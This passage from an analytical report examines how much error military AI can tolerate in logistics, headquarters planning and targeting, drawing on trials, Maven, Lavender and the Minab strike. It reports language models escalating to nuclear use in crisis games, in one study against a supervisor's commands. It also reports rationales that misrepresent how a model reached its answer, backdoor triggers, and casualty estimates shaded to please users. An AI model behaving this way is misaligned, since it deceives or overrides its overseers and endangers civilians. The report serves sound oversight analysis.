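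Data problems extend beyond one aircraft. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* called a lack of quality data one of the main obstacles to predictive maintenance.

### Why many logistics errors are forgiving

An error does little harm if somebody can find and correct it before its effects matter. If software orders too few oil filters for a base, a clerk will notice the low stock within days and order more. The mistake causes some extra work and perhaps a late oil change. By contrast, an officer who learns a day later that a strike hit the wrong building cannot undo the damage.

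Quick checks also make the error rate easier to measure. If a model forecasts next month's demand for 5,000 items, staff can compare all 5,000 forecasts with actual demand when the month ends. Planners can run the model alongside the old method for a few months, at little risk, to see which does better.

Forecast errors partly cancel out when added across many items. Suppose software forecasts demand of 100 units for each of 100 items, and each forecast is typically off by 20 units, or 20 percent. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by only about 200 units in 10,000, or 2 percent. The total is accurate enough for booking lorries and warehouse space, although some items will still run short.

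Forces can also make up for a mediocre forecast by holding spare stock. The formula that sets a threshold for acting also shows how much to hold. A planner should add another unit as long as the chance of needing it exceeds C/(C + M), where C is now how bad it is to have one unit too many and M how bad it is to be one short. If a shortage of boots is four times as bad as a surplus, the planner should stock enough to meet demand 80 percent of the time. If a shortage of some medical item is 99 times as bad, the figure is 99 percent. If the forecast for each is 100 units, and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the planner should stock about 117 units of boots and 147 of the medical item. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the planner would need about 193 units of the medical item. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra 46 units cost to buy,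 store and move.

### A worked example: printers and rotors

Suppose an air force uses one model to forecast which items will need replacing within a month. It applies the model to the toner cartridge in each of 1,000 office printers and to a rotor part in each of 1,000 helicopters. In each group, 20 items will run out or fail. The model flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. All the numbers are invented, and real rotor parts fail much less often.

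| | Toner cartridges | Rotor components |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Missed | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of each false alarm | $5 to store a cartridge that arrives early | $2,000 for an inspection |
| Cost of each miss | $50 while an office waits for toner | Possible loss of the crew and aircraft |

For the printers, the model's errors cost 49 × $5 plus 2 × $50, or $345 a month. Without the model, offices would run out 20 times, which would cost $1,000. The model is worth using, and nobody needs to check its output.

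For the helicopters, the false alarms cost $98,000 a month, which an air force might well accept for the sake of safety, but the two missed failures are a problem. Suppose scheduled inspections overlook only one failing component in 1,000, so that a component fails in flight about once every four years. If the air force cancelled the inspections and relied on the forecast, two components would fail in flight every month.

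To match the inspections, the model would have to catch 99.9 percent of failing components. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, testers could show this only by running the model on about 3,000 failing components without a miss. At 20 a month, collecting that many would take more than 12 years.

The air force could still use the model alongside the inspections. If the two made mistakes independently, only one failing component in 10,000 would get past both, or about one every 42 years. The forecast is therefore useful as a supplement to the inspections, even though its error rate is intolerable in a replacement for them. Officials from the services made a similar point to GAO, stressing that mechanics must not set aside preventive maintenance critical to safety. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a crack deep inside the metal might escape both the sensors and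 the inspector, and an inspector who has seen a clean forecast may look less carefully.

Wood and colleagues warn that catastrophic failures of flight-critical parts often destroy the data along with the aircraft, so a model may learn mostly from failures that crews survived. It could then be least accurate on catastrophic failures, which matter most. A test based on the same records would not reveal this, because it would lack those failures too.

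### When there is no time to correct a mistake

Medical supply lacks most of the features that let logistics tolerate error. Refrigerated red blood cells keep for about six weeks and platelets for about a week, so a hospital cannot simply stockpile large amounts. Forecasts can also be right in total but wrong for individual hospitals. If one field hospital has 20 units of blood too many and another has 20 too few, the errors cancel out in the total, but patients at the second hospital may bleed to death.

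Medical evacuation leaves even less room for error. Software that helps with it may be classed as logistics, but its mistakes can be as irreversible as a mistaken strike. For example, software might rank casualties for the last place on a helicopter. If it ranks a soldier with internal bleeding too low, medics may discover the mistake only after the helicopter has left.

The tolerable error in ammunition and fuel forecasts depends on how far away the enemy is. Suppose a unit has enough ammunition for three days at the forecast rate but uses it 50 percent faster, so it will run out after two. The unit notices after the first day and asks for more, but the delivery takes two days, so it has no ammunition on the third day. On a training ground, the soldiers would miss a day's shooting, but in contact with the enemy they would be unable to return fire.

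Keeping large reserves to cover errors works less well near the front than in a warehouse. An unnecessary fuel delivery exposes its drivers to attack, so both overestimates and underestimates can lead to deaths. The Pentagon already has difficulty supplying forces in contested areas, as GAO noted in 2026, and planners cannot assume the next convoy will arrive on time.

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Someone with access to a maintenance network could insert false sensor readings that ground a fleet just before an attack, or delete warnings so that damaged aircraft keep flying. The attacker would choose errors that push in the same direction, so they would not cancel out. The errors could also affect planning or targeting if software for those tasks used the same records.

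The enemy can also make forecasts worse without access to the network, by changing conditions so that they no longer match those the model learned from. Wood and colleagues warn that the retraining this requires could itself disrupt operations. They add that in a war of attrition, commanders may give some vehicles only minimal maintenance because they expect to lose them soon. A model trained in peacetime would keep recommending repairs that no longer made sense.

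Physical checks offer some protection against false data. If an attacker has falsified 10 percent of a depot's records, staff who check 30 random items against the shelves have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. But if the attacker has changed only five records out of 10,000, the chance is about 1.5 percent. Random checks will usually catch widespread tampering but miss a few targeted changes to the records for ammunition, blood or rotor parts, so staff need to check those items one by one.

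## How much error can command and control bear?

Mistakes in a headquarters are harder to find than errors in a parts forecast, because a headquarters mainly produces assessments, plans and orders that other people build on. When a parts forecast is wrong, a mechanic can usually find out by examining the part.

### What AI does in a headquarters

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how decision support software works in a headquarters. The software takes in many kinds of reports, links them in one data store, produces displays and options for each user, and sends out orders once a person approves them. The table gives an invented example of an error in each main task.

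| Task | Example of an error | When the staff would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Merge reports | Two sightings of one tank company appear on the map as two companies | When another source contradicts the map, perhaps days later |
| Summarise reports | The summary leaves out that a source was unsure | Possibly never, unless someone reads the original |
| Draft courses of action | The plan uses a bridge that cannot carry tanks | When an engineer checks the route, or when the tanks arrive |
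| Compare plans | The ranking gives too little weight to the danger to civilians | Possibly never, because nobody carries out the rejected plans |
| Allocate forces | A mission goes to a pilot who is not qualified to use its weapon | When the squadron reads the order, usually within hours |

The tolerable error rate depends heavily on the last column. If software assigns the wrong pilot in 5 percent of missions, squadrons will have to make some phone calls to correct the assignments. If it leaves out an important warning in 5 percent of summaries, the commander misses those warnings and has no sign that anything is wrong.

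### How one wrong assumption spreads

American joint forces plan most air strikes in a 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine in detail:

1. Senior commanders set objectives.
2. Staff draw up a prioritised list of targets.
3. Planners choose weapons for each target, then match them with aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers.
4. Staff turn this plan into an order that gives each aircraft its route, times, call sign and radio frequencies.
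5. Crews fly the missions over 24 hours, and analysts assess the results for the next list.

Each step relies on the ones before it. Suppose a database lists a tanker as available when it is under repair. Planning software assigns eight strike aircraft to refuel from it, then adds four escorts and two jamming aircraft to protect them. The missions of 14 aircraft now depend on one wrong entry. If the order has 2,000 entries, its error rate is 0.05 percent, yet none of those missions can go ahead as planned.

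The existing process has its own errors. Staff do much of the work in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands often hold different versions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a target may move to the no-strike list while an old copy still shows it as a target, which could lead to civilian deaths. A single shared database would prevent that mistake, but any wrong entry in it would reach everyone at once, with no second copy to reveal it.

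Software also makes late changes easier. Adding one urgent target can mean moving aircraft, tankers and escorts across the whole plan, which people can rarely work out in time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocating forces with software might take a few hours, including review, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. A headquarters could use the time saved to strike sooner or to check the plan more thoroughly. It can accept a higher error rate from the software only if it spends enough of that time on checking.

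### Why a plan has no simple error rate

Some parts of a plan are either right or wrong. An ordinary program can check, for every mission, whether an aircraft has enough fuel to return. A headquarters can therefore demand an error rate close to zero for such facts, as long as its data are correct. Other parts are matters of judgement, and two experienced officers could reasonably disagree about whether to attack at dawn or wait for reinforcements.

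The outcome of an operation doesn't show whether the plan was good either. A plan with a 70 percent chance of success will fail three times in ten, even if it was the best available. Testers would need many similar operations to find out whether a planning tool's estimate of 70 percent is accurate. Even with 100, the observed success rate could easily fall anywhere between 61 and 79 percent, and no war includes 100 operations that are alike.

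*AI for Military Decision-Making*, an earlier CSET paper (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), compares predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss. Someone who has watched thousands of tosses knows the odds very well but still cannot say how the next one will land. Similarly, more data can reduce a commander's uncertainty about the enemy only so far. Combat data are also scarce, and the enemy tries to corrupt them. The paper therefore advises more scrutiny of predictions about human behaviour than of those based on well-understood physics, such as where a missile will land.

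### What the DASH trials measured

The US Air Force has tried to measure the quality of plans anyway. In 2025 it began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build tools for one part of battle management in about two weeks, and the Air Force compares the results with those of military staff working without the tools. The Air Force said that in the first trial, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The table shows three later trials, the last of which combined several tools under the name MASH.

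| Trial | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons and aircraft to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes for three | Error rates similar to people's, with one tool about 70 percent valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafted courses of action | Under a minute, while staff took about 19 minutes | 97 percent viable for the best tool, 48 percent for staff |
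| MASH, May 2026 | Identified objects, matched forces to them and drafted plans | Five or six tasks in the time that one had taken | No figures in the first reports |

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, of which about 90 would be flawed at 70 percent validity. No staff would read them all, so the validity of the solutions the software ranks highest matters far more than the average, but the published results give only the average.

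The errors were also hard to spot. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general involved in the programme described them as subtle, such as a plan that failed to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan for such errors, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write three plans of their own. The software would still offer more choice, but it would save time only if the officer checked one or two plans or if another program did most of the checking.

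One correction to the algorithm would have raised that tool's validity from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so most of its errors had a single cause. The developers can fix it, but until they do, a headquarters could receive a whole batch of plans with the same flaw.

The most striking result came from DASH 3, where the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" twice as often as those of American, Canadian and British staff, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article. But the comparison favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but they also had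 to protect a drifting navy ship and investigate a strange electronic signal. They had to remember about 20 pages of material, while the company with the best tool had cleaned up the same material in advance so its software could read it.

Real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, so the trial is fairly good evidence that software can keep track of more constraints than tired people can. It is much weaker evidence about how well the software would plan from late, contradictory reports. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

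The low human score also complicates Britain's idea that AI may only need to do as well as the people it replaces. A tool that got half its plans wrong would pass against a 48 percent baseline. An experienced staff with a normal amount of time would provide a fairer baseline.

Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If software performed each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, about 67 percent of plans would contain no mistakes. In MASH, which began to test this kind of chain, tools from different companies passed their results to one another, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. If the first tool in such a chain mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher, the others may perform their own steps correctly and still produce a plan based on that mistake.

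The Air Force held another DASH in the summer of 2026. Its public account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports faster work but does not give the share of plans that were viable. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to real command, but graders will find it harder to agree on which plans are viable.

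### Invented facts and reasons

Language models sometimes state things that are false or unsupported by their sources, which developers call hallucination. In a headquarters, a model might invent an enemy battalion or cite a report that doesn't exist. The Air Force observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but it did not say how many outputs its staff checked. If they checked 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The tools also worked from a fixed briefing package, so they were less likely to invent things than a model answering open questions from memory. A low rate in that test is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would invent something while summarising a day of intelligence reports.

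A language model can also give false reasons for a recommendation. Probasco and colleagues warn that its explanation may fit what the user expects and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Reading a convincing rationale is therefore no substitute for checking the plan, and it may make an officer less inclined to check.

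Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that can be shared with allies. They would leave aircraft allocation to conventional scheduling algorithms like those parcel companies use. This division is sensible because people can compare a rewritten order with the original line by line.

### Language models in crisis games

A workable plan can still be unwise because of how an enemy might respond. Researchers have studied this risk by having language models play national leaders or recommend actions in simulated crises.

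Early results were worrying. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to war, over 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models escalated at first, and they showed no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

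More recent models have produced mixed results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

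GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A test without deadlines would have made it look far more cautious than it was. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen very severe actions in both of those cases. The games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged aggression. A model that plays a leader may also behave differently from one that advises a staff.

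Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

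Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. This is far below the rates in Payne's games, partly because a game involves many decisions. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. A low rate per answer can thus add up to a high risk over a long crisis. But 28 percent is still well below Payne's figures, so the test's set-up probably matters a great deal too.

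Threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Across all the models, the share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. The language of the prompt can also matter. They cite a finding, the subject of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

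The benchmark can measure how consistent a model's advice is, but not its error rate, because the prompts have no correct answers. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would get one confident answer, with no sign that another run might give very different advice.

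A headquarters could ask the same question several times and alert an officer when the answers conflict. This takes little effort, but it will miss some problems. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers on average, a set of five answers will include no such recommendation about a third of the time. The check also won't catch bad advice that a model gives consistently. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

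### When should a headquarters rely on the software?

CSET's two papers and a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, all favor using AI decision support with safeguards, but none gives a tolerable error rate. Probasco and colleagues come closest, advising commanders to set criteria for when, where and in what context a unit may use a tool, and to withdraw permission when conditions change. Their model is the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship-defense gun that crews may set to fire automatically only under strict conditions. Under similar rules, a commander might let a planning tool rank plans for a familiar type of mission but only check fuel and timing for a new one.

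They also recommend that units train and formally qualify operators, regularly recertify them on the tools, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record incidents. The incident records may be the most useful of these for setting thresholds. If staff recorded every error they found in a draft plan and when they found it, commanders would learn which errors usually go unnoticed until someone acts on the order.

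In the think tank memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call decision support software a neglected source of military risk. They argue that officials have given it little scrutiny on the assumption that a person still makes the decision. But the software selects the information and options that the person sees, so an officer who chooses carefully among three plans cannot choose a fourth that the software left out.

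Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn about errors that ordinary testing may not find. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. A model might also understate likely civilian casualties because its users prefer plans that can go ahead. They say researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments with advanced models, and that such failures could plausibly occur in military use. Their remedies include extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support, naming a person who is accountable for each engagement, setting reliability standards for purchases, and funding more testing and training.

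In their 2026 CSET paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put more weight on gaining experience. They want the military to make its scattered data available to the software and to deploy new tools in command centres during real operations, as it did with the Maven targeting system. Real use would reveal problems that no exercise reproduces, but it would also expose people to errors that testers had missed. As a compromise, the software could plan alongside the existing staff, who would compare the two plans before issuing any orders.

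### Why nuclear command is different

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The United States went beyond the launch decision in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

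Speed is the usual argument for letting a machine decide, and it is a strong one for a ship under missile attack, where holding fire is usually the worse mistake. With nuclear weapons, launching in response to a false alarm is the worse mistake, because it could start a nuclear war. A country that waited during a real attack could lose some of its missiles and perhaps its leaders, but it could still retaliate if it had missile submarines at sea. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times as bad as waiting wrongly, the threshold formula implies that a country should launch only when the probability of a real attack exceeds 99.9 percent.

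Any warning system would struggle to reach that figure because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, about 97 percent of the alarms will be false. A real attack would be more likely during a crisis, but nobody knows how much more likely, and testers have no real attacks to check the system against. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. An automatic response would have been faster but wrong, whereas the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

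A promise that humans will control the launch does not specify how much AI may contribute to the warnings and options a leader sees. Jensen and colleagues stress that language models could shape those assessments even if no state lets a model make the launch decision. A president with ten minutes to act is unlikely to find an error in a summary, so the tolerable error rate for that summary is much closer to that for the launch decision than to that for ordinary staff work.

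## How much error can targeting bear?

The law of war limits how much targeting error an armed force may accept, whatever it expects to gain. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States and Israel have not, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the treaty's central rules on defining and verifying targets also reflect customary law, which binds states that never joined.

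### What the law of war requires

Four rules matter most for probabilistic outputs:

- Distinction: Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 52 allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
- Presumption of civilian status: in case of doubt, Article 50 requires forces to treat a person as a civilian. Article 52 does the same for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as homes and schools.
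- Precautions: Article 57 requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't.
- Proportionality: Articles 51 and 57 forbid attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Under the first rule, a correct label can become outdated. If an army turned a barracks into a clinic last year, the building is no longer a lawful target, even if a database had correctly listed it as a barracks for the previous 20 years.

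None of the four rules contains a number. They have to work both for a soldier with two seconds to decide and for a staff with two months, and what is feasible differs greatly between them. Proportionality is even harder to express as a number, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit.

States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information. The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The July 2023 revision reversed this, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders must make this judgement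 in good faith, but the manual sets no percentage for how certain they must be. If software cannot identify a building, American forces must therefore treat it as civilian.

### What "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty" mean

American forces have described the certainty they need in words rather than numbers. Their rules of engagement for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 President Obama set a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, requiring "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The Trump administration lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty in 2017, President Biden restored near certainty in 2022, and President Trump relaxed the rules again in 2025. These counterterrorism rules were policy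 choices above the legal minimum, and they did not govern full-scale wars.

No published policy defines either phrase as a percentage. One officer might take reasonable certainty to mean 70 percent and another 95 percent. If each approved 1,000 strikes based on reports that barely met their standard, the first would hit 300 wrong targets and the second 50.

A strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as Crootof (2026) recounts in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. The general in charge said afterwards that his forces had acted on reasonable certainty. Because nobody had stated a probability, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard was too low or the officers were overconfident.

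### Could a percentage satisfy the law?

The case for setting an acceptable error percentage is that forces already accept some doubt in every strike, and a stated figure would at least let testers check whether a system meets it. It would also keep the standard from changing as a campaign speeds up.

One objection is that the law applies to each attack, while an error rate is an average over many. Suppose a model's reports are right 99 percent of the time, and an officer notices a playground in the picture in one of them. The 99 percent figure does not account for the playground, which gives the officer reason to doubt this report, so the presumption of civilian status applies.

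Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on what precautions are feasible. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes with 99 percent certainty about each target, ten of the targets are wrong, and a five-minute check of public maps would reveal eight of those errors. If the force has time for the check but skips it, it has not taken all feasible precautions. If it has no time and no other source, 99 percent might be enough.

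Some military lawyers also favour a sliding scale that requires more certainty to strike a minor target than one that is about to kill people. The threshold formula has the same logic, but it would let a large enough military gain justify striking something that is probably civilian, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption.

A percentage could therefore serve as a minimum that software must meet before its nominations reach an officer, but meeting it could not make a strike lawful. A numerical threshold can also become a formality. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and the secretary approved them all.

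### Errors that a later step can catch

Targeting is a chain of decisions, so the tolerable error at one step depends on what the later steps can correct. The table gives an invented example for each step.

| Step | Example of an error | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software misses a launcher under a camouflage net | Possibly nobody, unless another sensor finds it |
| Identify | Software labels a fuel lorry as a launcher | An analyst who opens the image |
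| Nominate | A target list includes a depot that closed years ago | A reviewer who checks the date of the intelligence |
| Approve | An officer underestimates how many people live next door | A drone crew that takes a last look before firing |
| Engage | A missile hits the wrong building | Nobody, unless the crew can still divert it |
| Assess | Analysts record a burnt-out decoy as a destroyed launcher | Analysts who study later pictures |

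False positives pass through several checks before anyone fires, but most false negatives don't, because analysts review what the software reported and seldom search images where it reported nothing.

A fairly high error rate can be tolerable early on if later checks catch most of the mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers catch 80 percent of those, and the drone crew catches half of the rest. Five wrong strikes remain, or about 0.5 percent of the total, compared with the software's error rate of 5 percent. But if the 50 errors come from an old database, and the reviewers and drone crew both use that database to identify buildings, they may catch none.

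A mistake in damage assessment, the last step, can also carry over into the next round of targeting. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the main American targeting system can read damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes. If a report wrongly records a launcher as destroyed, the new list may leave it out.

### The Maven Smart System

That system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO has also bought. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. The name "Maven" now covers both the models that label objects in pictures and the software platform around them, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports in a single display.

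According to Klare, commanders can use the platform to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It then suggests which unit should attack, with which munition and from which direction. A Pentagon official said it replaced eight or nine separate systems. The platform has included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, though the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over how the military may use the model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps find points of interest for intelligence officers.

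The only widely cited accuracy figures concern the recognition models. They come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Air Force Times repeats them:

| | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Human analysts | 84% |
| Maven | About 60% |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |

These figures are more than two years old, and the models have probably improved. They also don't separate false positives from false negatives. If Maven got 40 percent of objects wrong mainly by missing them, analysts would lose some targets, but if it mainly mislabelled lorries as tanks, analysts who trusted it would approve strikes on lorries. The fall in bad weather matters more than the average, since a force that relied on the 60 percent figure would greatly overestimate Maven's accuracy on a foggy day. Camouflage has a similar effect. Air Force Times quotes an interviewee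 in Ukraine, Matviyuk, who said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets there because crews hide them.

Such a model can still help analysts choose which pictures to open, but acting directly on what it finds is dangerous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed near the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

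If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to infer that the people inside were a threat. A recognition score of 0.99 for "vehicle" contains no information about who is in it.

Shabibi also examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The article says harm increased after the software arrived, but the increase cannot show that the software was responsible, because the military keeps secret which strikes the software supported. The military may not know itself. According to Airwars, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong or compare them with other strikes.

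### Lavender and the 10 percent error rate

The best-known error rate in military targeting is that of Lavender, the Israeli database that ranks people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The figure comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Israel disputes the report, and no outside investigator has examined the system.

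According to those officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

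The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The database exists in both accounts, but they differ on whether it predicted anything and how carefully people checked the results.

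If the officers' account is accurate, 10 percent of the 37,000 people marked, or 3,700, would have been marked wrongly. Nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked, so the number of wrongful deaths can't be worked out from this figure. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 14 percent. The officers also said the army changed the threshold for counting someone as a militant, and each time it lowered the threshold, the sample became a worse guide to the new list.

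The check may also have measured the wrong thing. A link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since Hamas also ran ministries and a civilian police force. The officers said the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people with the same name as a militant. If the check counted some of these people as correct because they had a link to Hamas, more than 10 percent of the people marked were not lawful targets.

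Even a perfect list would not have prevented most of the permitted harm. With 100 strikes on people from the list and 15 bystanders allowed for each, the rules would permit up to 1,500 civilian deaths in addition to the ten people wrongly marked. The strikes on those ten would hit no militant, so any bystanders killed in them would die for no military advantage. An officer assessing proportionality should account for that chance, but can do so only if told the error rate.

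### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 hit targets much faster than earlier ones. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count that Klare cites. More than 1,000 of those strikes came in the first 24 hours. Senior officials confirmed that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

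The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings. There is no public count of strikes that hit the wrong thing. Even if only one target in 10,000 were wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets would probably include one or two mistakes. Testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show that a targeting process was that reliable.

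### What happened at the Minab school

On the first day of the war, 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations mission put the deaths at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children. The number of munitions remains unknown, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

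There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible, although it has not officially accepted responsibility and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Weapons experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate. A preliminary US military inquiry reached the same conclusion, according to two officials who spoke to The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026).

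Satellite pictures also show how the building changed. It was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, three public entrances were opened and the walls were painted blue and pink. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed it as part of the base, and that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the old entry without checking it against current images.

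The rest of the explanation comes mainly from unnamed officials. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They described several failures:

- An analyst noticed the changes to the building in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database.
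- The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command, and none of these specialists reviewed the site.
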